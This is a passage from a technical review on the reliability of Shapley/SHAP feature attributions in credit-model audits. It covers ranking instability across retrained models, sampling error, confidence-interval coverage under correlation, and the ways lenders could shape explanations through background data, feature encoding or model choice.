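Létoffé and colleagues compared the five top-ranked features under the new method with those from the SHAP program on eleven data sets. They report "essentially no correlation", but their figures vary widely. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.84 for a small data set of flower measurements, between 0.3 and 0.4 for census data on income, and zero for images of handwritten digits. Since the two methods measure different things, low overlap does not by itself show that either is wrong.

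The counterexamples show that the size of a Shapley value does not prove whether a feature mattered to a decision. An auditor with query access can partly answer that question. One query that changes the decision while a set of features stays fixed proves that the set is not sufficient for the decision. A proof that a set is sufficient must cover every combination of values of the other features, which usually requires the model's formula. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, survey solvers that can produce such proofs. Many of these problems are intractable in the worst case, but modern solvers handle many large instances.

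### One ranking for many models

Bilodeau's theorem and the Boolean examples concern one fixed model. Lenders also retrain their models, and many models may predict equally well. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask whether one ranking of the features can serve for all of them. They rank features by overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value, and want the ranking to be:

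- Faithful: if a model gives feature j a larger attribution than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair. This has nothing to do with completeness in Bilodeau's theorem.

Their premise is that for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives the first a larger attribution and another model gives the second a larger one. They prove that no ranking can then have all three properties:

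1. Take two correlated features, j and k. By the premise, model f gives j the larger attribution and model f′ gives k the larger one.
2. A complete ranking must put one of them on top, say j.
3. A stable ranking then puts j above k for f′ as well.
4. A faithful ranking puts k above j for f′, which contradicts the previous step.

The proof is correct but adds little to its premise, since one ranking can't agree with two models that order the same two features differently. The theorem's relevance to oversight depends on whether the models a lender might deploy disagree in this way, but the premise requires only that two such models exist in the class. The class of linear models meets that requirement even if one of the two predicts very poorly.

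Caraker and colleagues argue for the premise from symmetry. Suppose that swapping features j and k leaves the joint distribution of the features and the outcome unchanged. Then swapping them inside a model produces an equally accurate model with the two attributions swapped. If training is random and treats the two features alike, each ranking of the two occurs half the time.

Real features are rarely interchangeable, so a model that reverses their ranking usually loses some accuracy, and in practice the size of that loss matters. Suppose the outcome is 1.1·X1 + 0.9·X2 plus noise of variance 1, and both features have variance 1 and correlation ρ. A model with the coefficients swapped ranks X2 first, and its mean squared error is higher by 0.2² × 2(1 − ρ). The table gives this increase as a percentage of the noise variance, both for these coefficients and for coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5.

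| Correlation | Swapping 1.1 and 0.9 | Swapping 1.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 200% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.8% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 0.08% | 2% |

With a correlation of 0.9, a lender would hardly notice the first swap but certainly notice the second, so the premise is plausible for strongly correlated features of similar importance and doubtful for other pairs. The training method also matters, because a lender that fits an ordinary logistic regression to the same data twice gets the same coefficients, and its ranking cannot change unless the data do. For less predictable methods, Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. They propose averaging attributions over many models, which gives up completeness by allowing ties.

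The ranking of two features can also reverse when their attributions barely change. At ρ = 0.99, replacing the model f(X) = X1 with f(X) = X2 reverses the ranking by Shapley effects, although each share moves by only two percentage points. Marginal attributions, by contrast, shift entirely from one feature to the other. An overseer who sees only a ranked list cannot tell whether the features were nearly tied or the attribution moved entirely from one to the other.

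### Results that need further assumptions

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unevenly different types of model divide credit between correlated features, using axioms that the basic theorem does not require. For gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, they assume that a feature's attribution is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. They also assume a formula for those counts, in which the feature chosen first takes most of the shared signal. The first feature's attribution is then 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's.

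Their own measurements of split counts do not follow this formula closely:

| | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted ratio | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Measured, trees of depth 1 | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Measured, trees of depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Measured, trees of depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Measured, trees of depth 10 | 2.25 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

They fit a correction factor for depths 1, 3 and 6, report that even the corrected formula fits poorly at depth 10, and describe the bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. They also make too strong a claim about Lasso regression, giving it an infinite ratio at any positive correlation on the grounds that it keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group. Lasso keeps both of two positively correlated features if they have equal effects and the penalty is light. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the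 deductions, but it cannot establish that real training methods obey the axioms.

For conditional attribution, they extend the basic theorem to pairs of features with equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. They accept that a large enough difference in effects would settle the order, but their evidence on how large it must be is inconsistent. For a correlation of 0.9 and a difference in effects of 0.2, the order flips in 48% of comparisons in one of their tables and in none in another.

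### The corollary about fairness audits

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues consider an audit for discrimination. The model uses both a proxy for a protected trait and a legitimate feature that is strongly correlated with the proxy and about equally important. An auditor examines one trained model and flags the proxy if it ranks above the legitimate feature. They conclude that the auditor is as likely to flag the proxy as not, and that two auditors who examined separately trained models would disagree half the time.

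This follows if the two features are exactly interchangeable, but the corollary only requires the gap between their average attributions to be small compared with the variation between training runs. Under the paper's formula for how often rankings flip, a gap of one standard deviation would rank the more important feature higher in about 84% of runs, so the audit would be unreliable but much better than chance.

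The corollary also applies only to audits that rely on a ranking and draw conclusions beyond the model they examined. If a lender trains twenty models and deploys one, only that one affects applicants. A regulator investigating its decisions wants an explanation faithful to that model, whether or not the other nineteen agree. With query access, the regulator can change the proxy while holding the other inputs fixed and see whether the score moves. It can also compare scores between groups without any attribution. The findings would still be true of the deployed model even if retraining would have produced a different model.

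Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that observational data cannot establish whether a model's reasoning treats groups alike unless the auditor makes causal assumptions. Changing an entry in an applicant's record shows how the program responds to that entry, but not how the record would have differed if the applicant had belonged to another group.

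An auditor also cannot tell from querying one model whether a ranking would survive retraining, and needs access to the training process to find out. Caraker and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of models an auditor must train to tell a stable order from an arbitrary one with at most a one-in-three chance of error. If the gap between two features is a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, the bound is 13 models, while the standard statistical test they recommend would need about 570.

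## Experiments that repeat the explanation or retrain the model

An applicant's Shapley attributions can change from one run to the next for three reasons. The SHAP software may draw a different random sample when it estimates them. The lender or auditor has only a limited number of records for estimating how the features are related. Retraining may also produce a different model that predicts equally well. More computation removes the first source of variation, and more data reduces the second. The third can remain despite both, because when features are strongly correlated, models that rely on different ones may be almost equally accurate.

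### Running the same explanation again

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the random seed of the explanation software and the random seed of the training program separately. They used one data set on income, one on diabetes and two on credit (German Credit, with 988 records, and Give Me Some Credit, with 45,000). Their models ranged from single decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. They computed marginal attributions for each test case five times, each time with a new sample of 100 background records, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

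One of their measures was the straight-line distance between two lists of attributions. Another was the Jaccard distance between the two sets of top three features, which is one minus the fraction of the combined features that appear in both sets. A third compared the whole rankings and gave more weight to the highest-ranked features.

They simulated random explanations to judge whether a difference was large. For the straight-line distance, they twice divided a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random, favouring the same third of the features each time. For the rankings, they shuffled one ranking slightly in two independent ways. They then counted how often two real runs differed by more than the lowest of these reference levels.

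Almost no pair of runs differed by more than the reference level in straight-line distance. But with the FT-Transformer and randomly chosen backgrounds, the top three features differed by more than the reference level in 28% of comparisons on German Credit, 30% on diabetes, 24% on income and 49% on Give Me Some Credit.

Hwang and colleagues call the first result an illusion of stability, but much of the contrast comes from the reference levels. For Give Me Some Credit, their formula gives a lowest reference distance of about 0.125. Explanations from random backgrounds were on average within about 0.01 of the explanation from the full background, so two runs would have to differ by far more than that to exceed it. For the top three features, replacing one gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5, which is above the reference level, so the 49% is the share of comparisons in which the top three changed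 at all.

That plain frequency is still troubling for a lender that sends out lists of reasons. The top-ranked feature differed in 43% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, but only 4% on German Credit and 6% on diabetes. For one German Credit applicant, whose predicted probability of being a bad risk was 0.94, no two of the five runs gave the same top three features. The number of existing credits ranked second in one run and eleventh in another. This applicant was unusual, since for the median applicant in that data set, three features each appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

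Confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) generally had more stable explanations than those between 0.4 and 0.6, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset the reverse held for several types of model. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attributions there are small and close together, so small errors change their order. Only 6.7% of borrowers in this dataset fell seriously behind on payments, so many of the confident predictions are probably that the borrower will repay, and these would never lead to a refusal notice.

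Explanations vary less when the software uses more background records. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of comparisons with a changed top three fell from 49% with 100 background records to 19% with 1,600. On diabetes, the changes disappeared when the software used all 313 training records. For the neural networks on German Credit, 9–13% of comparisons still differed with the full background, because 16 features form 65,536 sets and the software evaluated at most 1,024 of them. Evaluating every set would remove this variation too.

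Explaining 9,000 cases with 100 background records took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per case, so a lender that needs explanations only for refused applicants could use a much larger background. It could also fix the random seed to make the list of reasons repeatable, but the list would still depend on which 100 people happened to be sampled.

### Steadier explanations of a different quantity

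Some programs compress the background. The K-means method sorts the records into clusters and uses one representative of each, which Kernel SHAP weights by cluster size. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. However, on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those computed with the full background in 78–90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For the decision tree, they differed in 89% of comparisons with K-means and 6% with random backgrounds.

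A model's output for an average person can differ from its average output. If a model returns x², and x is −1 for half of the background and 1 for the other half, the average output is 1. Replacing the background with a single representative at its average, x = 0, gives an output of 0. Repeating the calculation gives 0 every time, so the result is stable, but it is the baseline for a different comparison group.

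Conditional attribution is also subject to sampling error. On the diabetes data, the leading feature differed between repeated conditional estimates in 5–6% of comparisons, and between repeated marginal estimates in 7–9%.

### Confidence intervals for importance

A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty due to a limited sample. If an analyst drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the estimand. The share that actually do is the interval's coverage.

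In 2020, Brian Williamson and Jean Feng developed confidence intervals for a Shapley measure of feature importance. They define the worth of a set of features as the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses only those features. If R², the share of the outcome's variance that a predictor explains, measures accuracy, the best predictor is the expected outcome given those features. The quantity they estimate is then a Shapley effect for the best possible predictor, expressed as a share of the outcome's variance. It describes how informative a feature is about default, which may differ from how much a particular lender's model relies on that feature.

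Analysts more often summarise a feature's importance by averaging its absolute or squared SHAP values. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct intervals for the general form

θp = E|φj(X)|^p

where φj(X) is the marginal attribution to feature j and p is at least 1. Setting p to 1 gives the average absolute value, and setting it to 2 gives the average square. The attribution is again for the best possible predictor of the outcome, which the analyst has to estimate from data.

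Fitting a model and averaging |φ|^p, the p-th power of the absolute SHAP value, gives a biased estimate. The bias shrinks too slowly for a standard confidence interval to be valid, unless the fitted model approaches the truth faster than flexible machine-learning methods can. Whitehouse and colleagues add terms that cancel the leading part of the bias. When p is below 2, |φ|^p is not smooth enough at zero for the standard theory, so they also replace it with a smooth curve. They prove that the resulting estimates follow a normal distribution in large samples, so analysts can build confidence intervals in the usual way.

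One of their assumptions is that the hybrids used in marginal attribution must be combinations that can really occur. Another limits how much more common a hybrid may be than the same combination among real people. The ratio of the two densities, raised to some power above 2, must have a finite average over real people. They call this "a mild regularity assumption", but it excludes a great deal. For two standard Gaussian features with correlation ρ, the average of the ratio raised to the power q is finite only if

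|ρ| < 1/q

Since q must exceed 2, the assumption fails at any correlation of 0.5 or more. This theorem does not guarantee that the intervals work in such cases, though they still might.

### What happens to coverage under correlation

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides intervals for a conditional measure. It defines the worth of a set of features as minus the mean squared difference between the model's output and its expected output given those features. This equals the variance that the set explains minus a constant, so the estimand is the unnormalised Shapley effect. Unlike the two measures above, this measure can describe a lender's actual model.

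The method must estimate how every set of features predicts the others, so it fits a copula, which describes how the features depend on each other without describing their separate distributions. The theorem requires the estimated copula to approach the true one quickly enough and the density to stay above a positive constant on a bounded region. The second condition excludes the Gaussian data in the paper's simulations. The theorem also excludes features whose importance is exactly zero, although an auditor looking for a banned input would most like to show that its importance is zero. In simulations, a test of whether such a feature mattered still had the intended false-alarm rate of 5%.

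With 500 records and five independent features, the 95% intervals had coverage between 91% and 96%. Gnasso then correlated the first two features in the model f(X) = 2·X1 + X2 + X3.

| Correlation of X1 and X2 | Coverage for X1 | Coverage for X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

More data made the problem worse. In a second run at a correlation of 0.9, coverage for X1 fell from 76% with 500 records to 62% with 1,000 and 46% with 2,000. The reported standard error halved, but the actual spread of the estimates hardly changed.

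Gnasso attributes this to the difficulty of estimating conditional distributions when features are nearly collinear. The paper's settings suggest a simpler cause. At a correlation of 0.9, X1 adds 8.41 to the explained variance if it comes before X2 and 0.76 if it comes after, and its importance is the average of the two, 4.585. The program samples only 30 orderings of the features for each of three parts of the data. If all the records in a part share the same 30 orderings, as the formula suggests, an excess of one order over the other does not average out as records accumulate. It gives the estimate an extra error with a standard deviation of

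3.825 / √90 ≈ 0.40

where 3.825 is half the difference between 8.41 and 0.76. The reported standard error leaves this out. Combining the two predicts spreads of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43 at the three sample sizes, close to the observed 0.51, 0.46 and 0.46.

On this account, the intervals fail because of too little computation. Five features form only 32 sets, so the program could evaluate all of them and avoid the error. Gnasso varied the number of orderings and found no difference, but tested this only with independent features. In that case each feature adds the same amount in every order, so the error cannot arise.

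Another of the paper's simulations shows why a narrow interval can mislead even when it is correct. The model is f(X) = 2·X1 + X3, which ignores X2, a feature that has a correlation of 0.8 with X1. The conditional importance of X2 is 1.28, and its interval excluded zero in all 60 simulated samples. The marginal importance of X2 is 0, and its interval excluded zero in only 5% of them. Both methods worked as intended, but a regulator who used the conditional interval to check whether a lender's formula uses X2 would have wrongly concluded that it does in all 60 samples.

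An interval can also be centered on the wrong value. Gnasso generated two features that were most strongly related at low values, then fitted a Gaussian copula, which lacks this asymmetry. Coverage for those features fell to 80% and 88%. More records would narrow the interval around the value that the wrong copula implies.

Most of these intervals are for a feature's importance across a population. Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, come closer to individual explanations. They study how much a patient characteristic helps predict the benefit of a treatment, let its Shapley value differ between patients, and test whether the value is zero for everyone. They also provide a confidence band for a smoothed version of these values. They warn that the test may find no importance for a feature because it has many close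 substitutes.

### Which correlated feature a boosted model credits

The intervals above treat the model or the best predictor as fixed, but a lender that retrains its model may get a different one. This is easiest to see in gradient boosting, where each new tree is trained to predict the errors left by the earlier trees. At every split, the program chooses the feature that reduces the error most. If two features carry almost the same information, a tiny difference in the sampled records can decide which one it chooses, and that feature gets the credit for the information they share.

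*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proposes that this early choice reinforces itself. On this account, the errors left by the first tree slightly favour the feature it used, so later trees keep choosing that feature and it gets more and more of the credit.

They tested this on artificial data with 50 features in ten groups of five. Features within a group were equally correlated with each other and had equal effects on the outcome. They generated new data 50 times, ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value each time, and measured stability as the average rank correlation between repetitions. They compared the best of 30 tuned models with a single model of about 15,000 trees and with two ways of averaging attributions over separately trained models. One trains 30 models with different random seeds. The other, called DASH, trains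 200 models with varied settings, discards the less accurate ones and averages over a diverse selection of the rest.

| Method | Stability, ρ = 0 | Stability, ρ = 0.9 | Stability, ρ = 0.95 | Prediction error, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 | 0.613 |
| One very large model | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 | 0.733 |
| Average over 30 seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 | 0.576 |
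| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.591 |

As correlation rose, stability fell for the single models but stayed level for the averages. The numbers are all high because the groups differ in importance, which fixes most of the ranking. The top-five feature lists varied more. At a correlation of 0.9, their average overlap between repetitions was 0.92 for the 30 seeds and 0.86 for DASH, but about 0.55 for the best single model.

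These results show that a single boosted model gives an unstable ranking of correlated features, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. The very large model was less stable than the others even when the features were uncorrelated, and it predicted worse, so it may simply have fitted more noise. In another test, the credit within a group became steadily more concentrated as the researchers added trees to one model, but not when they averaged independent models with the same total number of trees. However, averaging would even out chance differences whatever their cause.

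A simple calculation also gives the opposite result. Suppose the outcome is A + B, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Each boosting step fits a straight line to one feature and adds a tenth of that line to the model. If the first step uses A, the remaining error has a covariance of 1.71 with A and 1.73 with B, so the next step chooses B, correcting the first choice. The advantage therefore does not follow from sequential fitting alone, though it may come from how trees, unlike straight lines, split the data.

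In tests on real data, the researchers kept the records fixed and changed only the training seeds. The differences were larger for a breast tumour dataset with 30 measurements, many of them nearly interchangeable. Stability was 0.38 for the best single model, 0.86 for the average over seeds and 0.93 for DASH. For a Californian housing dataset with eight features, the single model already had a stability of 0.97, and averaging made no significant difference.

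### The survey of 77 data sets

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues estimated how common such instability is. They trained 20 boosted models with different seeds on each of 77 public data sets and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. They counted a data set as unstable if the less common order of any such pair appeared in more than 10% of the models. By this criterion, 52 of the 77 data sets (68%) were unstable.

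The paper calls this a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. The less common order must appear in at least three of the 20 models to exceed 10%. If its true frequency is exactly 10%, that happens 32% of the time. Elsewhere, the paper gives the survey's power as about 60%, which matches a true frequency of 15%.

But the survey can also produce false alarms. A pair whose order truly reverses in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable. A single pair counted as unstable is enough to classify the whole data set as unstable, so a data set with 20 independent pairs of this kind would have a 79% chance of being classified that way. The share of data sets classified as unstable rose from 35% among those with fewer than 20 features to 93% among the rest, as we would expect if the number of pairs had a large effect. The 68% could therefore be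 too high or too low.

The criterion also ignores how important the features are. A reversal between the fortieth and forty-first features counts as much as one between the first and second, although only a reversal of the top two would affect a refusal notice. Caraker and colleagues simulated notices separately, using 10,000 applications with five income features, such as salary and bonus, correlated at 0.7. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on which of 25 models produced the explanation.

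Correlation does not always have this effect. In data on 32,581 loans from LendingClub, an applicant's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and the researchers found no unstable pairs.

The rankings also depend on the training settings. The survey's models each used random subsets of the records and features. In a separate test without this sampling, 50 models with different seeds gave identical rankings. Turning off the sampling doesn't make the ranking more trustworthy, because new data can still change it. When the researchers instead gave each model a different random draw of the training records, 45 pairs were unstable, compared with 67 when only the program's own sampling varied.

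The survey ranks features over a whole population, and averaging over many people cancels much of the explanation software's sampling error. This explains why the survey seems to conflict with Hwang and colleagues, who found that on their larger data sets the software caused more disagreement than retraining. In a test with 30 features, Caraker and colleagues found that repeating the explanation made 11% of all feature pairs unstable with 50 background records and 4% with 200, while retraining the neural network made 87% unstable. A regulator studying overall importance should therefore worry mainly about retraining, but both retraining and sampling error may affect an applicant with a single notice.

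### Averaging over models

Averaging attributions works because independent errors partly cancel. An average over 25 independently trained models varies about a fifth as much as the attribution from one model. Caraker and colleagues measured which sources of variation averaging reduces by combining seven data seeds with seven model seeds. For the best single model, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation in importance and the choice of data for 38%. With DASH, the variation due to the model fell by 86% and that due to the data by less than a third. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of arbitrary training choices but cannot replace a larger sample.

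Simple reseeding did as well as DASH when the outcome was a weighted sum of the features. When the outcome involved curved effects and interactions, DASH was more stable at high correlations. At a correlation of 0.9, DASH's stability was 0.887, compared with 0.857 for simple reseeding. Both methods were less stable than in the simpler case, possibly because the models had learned different interactions.

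The order of nearly tied features can remain unstable even after averaging over several models. In data on credit card customers in Taiwan, the bills for two consecutive months had a correlation of 0.95, and their order in the attribution ranking still reversed 16% of the time when each ranking was averaged over 25 models. It would be more accurate to report such features as tied.

### Orderings that every accurate model shares

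In 2023, Gabriel Laberge and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, under which one feature is reported as more important than another only if all equally accurate models rank them that way. Suppose that every such model ranks missed payments above income and debt, but some rank income above debt and others rank debt above income. The report would then place missed payments first and leave income and debt unordered. This partial order avoids the impossibility theorem on rankings because it doesn't require every pair to be ranked.

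The result depends on how much accuracy a model may lose and still count as equally accurate, a tolerance that someone has to choose and justify. In the earlier example, the outcome is 1.1·X1 + 0.9·X2 plus noise, and the features have a correlation of 0.9. Giving both features a coefficient of 1 raises the mean squared error by only 0.2% of the noise variance. If the true coefficients are 1.5 and 0.5, setting both to 1 raises it by 5%. A tolerance of 1% would therefore leave the ranking of the two features undetermined in the first case but not in the second.

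Retraining with one method tends to produce similar models, so even if 25 of them rank the features in the same order, another accurate model may reverse it. An auditor must therefore also consider models that nobody has trained. A short calculation covers every accurate linear model, but an exhaustive search is much harder for large collections of trees.

### Explaining a model that nobody deployed

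Attributions averaged over several models may not describe any of them. Suppose features A and B are nearly equal for everyone, and half of the trained models return 2A while the other half return 2B. For an applicant with a value of −1 on both features, the attributions to A and B are as follows.

| Model | Attribution to A | Attribution to B |
|---|---|---|
| 2A | −2 | 0 |
| 2B | 0 | −2 |
| Average of the attributions | −1 | −1 |

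If the lender deployed the first model, the average gives the applicant a false explanation of the decision. It attributes half of the low score to B, but correcting an error in B would not change the score. Caraker and colleagues accept this limit. They recommend DASH for checking whether a deployed model's ranking is trustworthy, and suggest that banks record the average beside the deployed model's own attributions.

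The artificial data could not reveal this problem because Caraker and colleagues scored each method's accuracy against an equal division of importance within every correlated group. A method that evens out the credit was bound to score well, while an explanation faithful to a model that used only A would have scored lower.

The objection doesn't apply if the lender deploys the averaged model. Shapley values are additive, so an averaged model's Shapley values are the averages of the separate models' values, as long as all the models use the same background data and output scale. A lender that scored each applicant with 30 models and based its decision on the mean score could give the averaged attributions as an exact account of that decision. It would have to run and maintain 30 models, but the explanation would also be stable.

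A lender with one model can instead report correlated features together. In the table, the attributions of A and B add up to −2 in every row. If A were salary and B total income, the lender could say that income lowered the score by 2 points, which would be true of the deployed model and remain true after retraining. Gnasso recommends the same grouping when correlations reach about 0.9. The applicant would not learn which of the two entries the model uses, so someone checking the file for an error would still need the deployed model's separate attributions.

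## How far an interested party can change an attribution

A lender that trains several equally accurate models may deploy the one whose explanations look best. If two attributions fit every decision an auditor has seen, whoever builds the model or runs the SHAP software can choose which one the auditor gets. Popoola and Sheppard report that researchers have misled SHAP-based audits without changing the model's decisions.

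Post-hoc explanations come from the party whose decision is in dispute. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that an explanation can build trust only if the recipient can test it and the provider expects to deal with the recipient again, because otherwise a false explanation has no consequences for the provider. A refused applicant gets one letter and usually has no way to test it.

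The lender can change an attribution mainly by choosing how the model behaves on inputs that never occur, which background data the software uses, how to encode and group the features, and which accurate model to deploy.

### Inputs that never occur

This freedom affects every marginal method, including Kernel SHAP and Baseline Shapley, because they all run the model on hybrids. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* measures the effect in the running example, with a correlation of 0.85. It compares f(X) = X1 with a second model that gives the same scores in a region containing about 99.9% of the data but also responds to X2 outside it. Both models had zero test error. Marginal attribution ranked X2 first for none of the 500 test points under the first model, but for more than half under the second.

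An auditor can query the model for the hybrids' scores, but the lender chose those scores and could have chosen others without changing any real applicant's score. To remove this freedom, the auditor must know which inputs can occur and use only those in the calculation.

### The comparison group

Suppose a linear model gives income, measured in standard deviations, a coefficient of 2, and an applicant's income is one standard deviation below the average of all applicants. The applicant's score doesn't depend on the comparison group, but the marginal attribution to income does. It is −2 if the applicant is compared with all applicants. It is −3 if the comparison is with approved applicants and their average income is half a standard deviation above the overall average. If the comparison is with refused applicants and their average income equals this applicant's, the attribution is 0 and the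 notice no longer lists income.

Sarpong and Commey cite a similar result for Integrated Gradients, where changing the reference input from zeros to the mean can reverse the sign of most attributions. They consider this a fault only if the analyst doesn't state the reference or presents the result as the only correct one. Conditional attributions can also be changed this way, because choosing a different population changes both the overall average and the averages given the known features.

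An auditor can prevent an interested party from choosing the comparison records by setting the rule for who belongs in the comparison group and independently drawing a large sample from it.

### Bins, categories and columns

Analysts routinely sort ages into bins or merge small categories before training a model. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied how such choices affect SHAP rankings. They trained gradient-boosted trees on two sets of 2018 survey data from Virginia. The first set covered 46,144 people, and the models used eight features to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. The second covered 25,524 people, and the models used 16 features to predict whether each person had public health insurance. Each category of a categorical feature had its own yes/no column (one-hot encoding).

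In their first experiments, Hwang and colleagues sorted ages into bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people, and retrained the model on each encoding. Age generally became less important as the number of bins fell. On the income data, with five or ten bins, age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings. Where age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. The changes affected some age groups much more than others.

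A shift of 20 places is possible with eight features only if the ranking counts each category's column separately. Many of those columns may have tiny attributions, so a long move down the list doesn't necessarily mean a large change in attribution. A fall from first to fifth matters more to an applicant because it could remove age from a notice that gives four reasons.

They also merged the four race categories in the income data (White, Black, Asian and other) into two, one group and everyone else. The average SHAP value of race fell whichever group they kept separate. When that group was White people, the average fell only slightly, but race was the top feature for far fewer people. When it was Asian people, the average and the number of people for whom race ranked first both fell substantially, although the average value of race among those few people was higher than before.

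The explanations in these results may still have been accurate. A model that sees only broad age bins has less information about age and may really rely on it less, and retraining alone can reorder features. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers kept the model fixed and changed only the data they gave the explainer. For one person in the income data, age ranked first with a SHAP value of 0.99. After the researchers sorted ages into 12 bins and replaced each age with the median of its bin, the value fell to 0.37 and age ranked fifth.

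Merging the White and Black categories, and the Asian and "other" categories, greatly reduced the importance attributed to race on both tasks, to nearly zero on the insurance task. The attributions still added up to the original decision in at least 98% of cases, so an auditor who checked only the totals would have found almost nothing wrong.

Binning changes an attribution because SHAP compares a person's feature values with those in a background dataset. If that dataset is a lender's applicants, an age of 30 may be unusual while "under 50" is typical. Merging categories can also erase the distinction an auditor cares about. Once White and Black applicants share a category, an attribution to that category can't show whether the model treats them differently.

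Hwang and colleagues measured the importance of race by adding up the SHAP values of the columns that encode it. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls the idea that this sum recovers the original feature's SHAP value "a common misconception". The two can differ because the Shapley rule divides interactions among the columns, so the result depends on how many columns there are.

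In the first loan example, debt received −25 points and missed payments −35, each including half of an interaction worth −10. Suppose the lender records missed payments in two columns, and the −10 appears only when debt and both columns are present. The Shapley rule now splits the −10 equally among the three, so debt receives −23.3 and the two columns together receive −36.7, although the applicant's score is the same.

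*The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021) shows that conditional attributions have the same problem. Treating all the columns of a feature as one player solves it, as *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) proves for categorical features. The Owen value, which extends the Shapley value to grouped players, gives the group the same total and divides it among the columns. The change that Hwang and colleagues saw after merging race categories may therefore come partly from having fewer columns.

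Encoding thus affects both marginal and conditional attributions. To prevent the lender from using encoding to change them, an auditor needs the original fields, the code that turns them into model inputs, and a grouping rule that the lender cannot change after seeing the results.

### Choosing among accurate models

Equally accurate models can give some applicants different scores, so their conditional attributions can differ as well as their marginal ones.

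*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) examined how far the choice of model can change an attribution, using 23 public data sets. The researchers trained a random forest with default settings on each one, then let an automated program try other models for an hour. For about a third of the data sets, none of the more accurate models the program found moved the forest's top feature out of the top three. For a similar share, almost all of them did. In data on heart disease, some of the more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of a patient's height on risk. A default random forest is fairly easy to improve on, though, so some models may have ranked the features differently because they were better.

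Sharma and colleagues conclude that redundancy among features determines how far SHAP values can change, and that when features are independent, SHAP values cannot change without a change in accuracy. The second claim holds for the best possible predictor but not for slightly less accurate models. Suppose the outcome is X1 + X2 plus noise of variance 1, and the features are independent with variance 1. The models 1.1·X1 + 0.9·X2 and 0.9·X1 + 1.1·X2 are equally accurate, but their marginal attributions differ.

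Correlation widens the range. If a regulator accepts any linear model whose mean squared error is within 1% of the noise variance of the best, the coefficient of X1 can be anywhere in the range

1 ± 0.1 / √(1 − ρ²)

For an applicant with a value of −1 on both features, the possible marginal attributions are as follows.

| Correlation | Attribution to X1 | Attribution to X1 and X2 together |
|---|---|---|
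| 0 | −1.10 to −0.90 | −2.14 to −1.86 |
| 0.9 | −1.23 to −0.77 | −2.10 to −1.90 |
| 0.99 | −1.71 to −0.29 | −2.10 to −1.90 |

*A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (2018) calls such a range a hacking interval. The interval runs from the smallest to the largest value a statistic can take over a set of acceptable analysis choices. At a correlation of 0.99, it would give a regulator reason not to read much into the attribution to X1 alone, but it would support a statement about the two features together.

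An auditor with access to the deployed model can determine what it does, but not whether the lender picked it for its explanations. To investigate that, the auditor needs the training data and preferably a record of the models the lender tried. Sharma and colleagues suggest that auditors train many plausible models and see where the reported SHAP value falls among the values those models produce. A value far in the tail would be suspicious. But if accurate models produce a wide range of values, a lender could choose a model with a convenient value that doesn't look unusual. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone does this in practice.

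### Fixing the choices before the audit

Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item reporting checklist that covers most of these choices. They ask analysts to state the exact output they are explaining, such as a probability or a score before conversion to a probability. They also ask for the feature groups, reference data, value function, sampling method, number of samples and random seeds.

A checklist filled in afterwards records the choices but doesn't limit them. A lender could try twenty settings and accurately report the one it liked best. The regulator would therefore need to fix the settings before anyone computes an attribution. Sharma and colleagues recommend registering analysis plans in advance for the same reason, but warn that a plan must be detailed enough to cover every model and setting an automated search might try.

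### Recomputing the values

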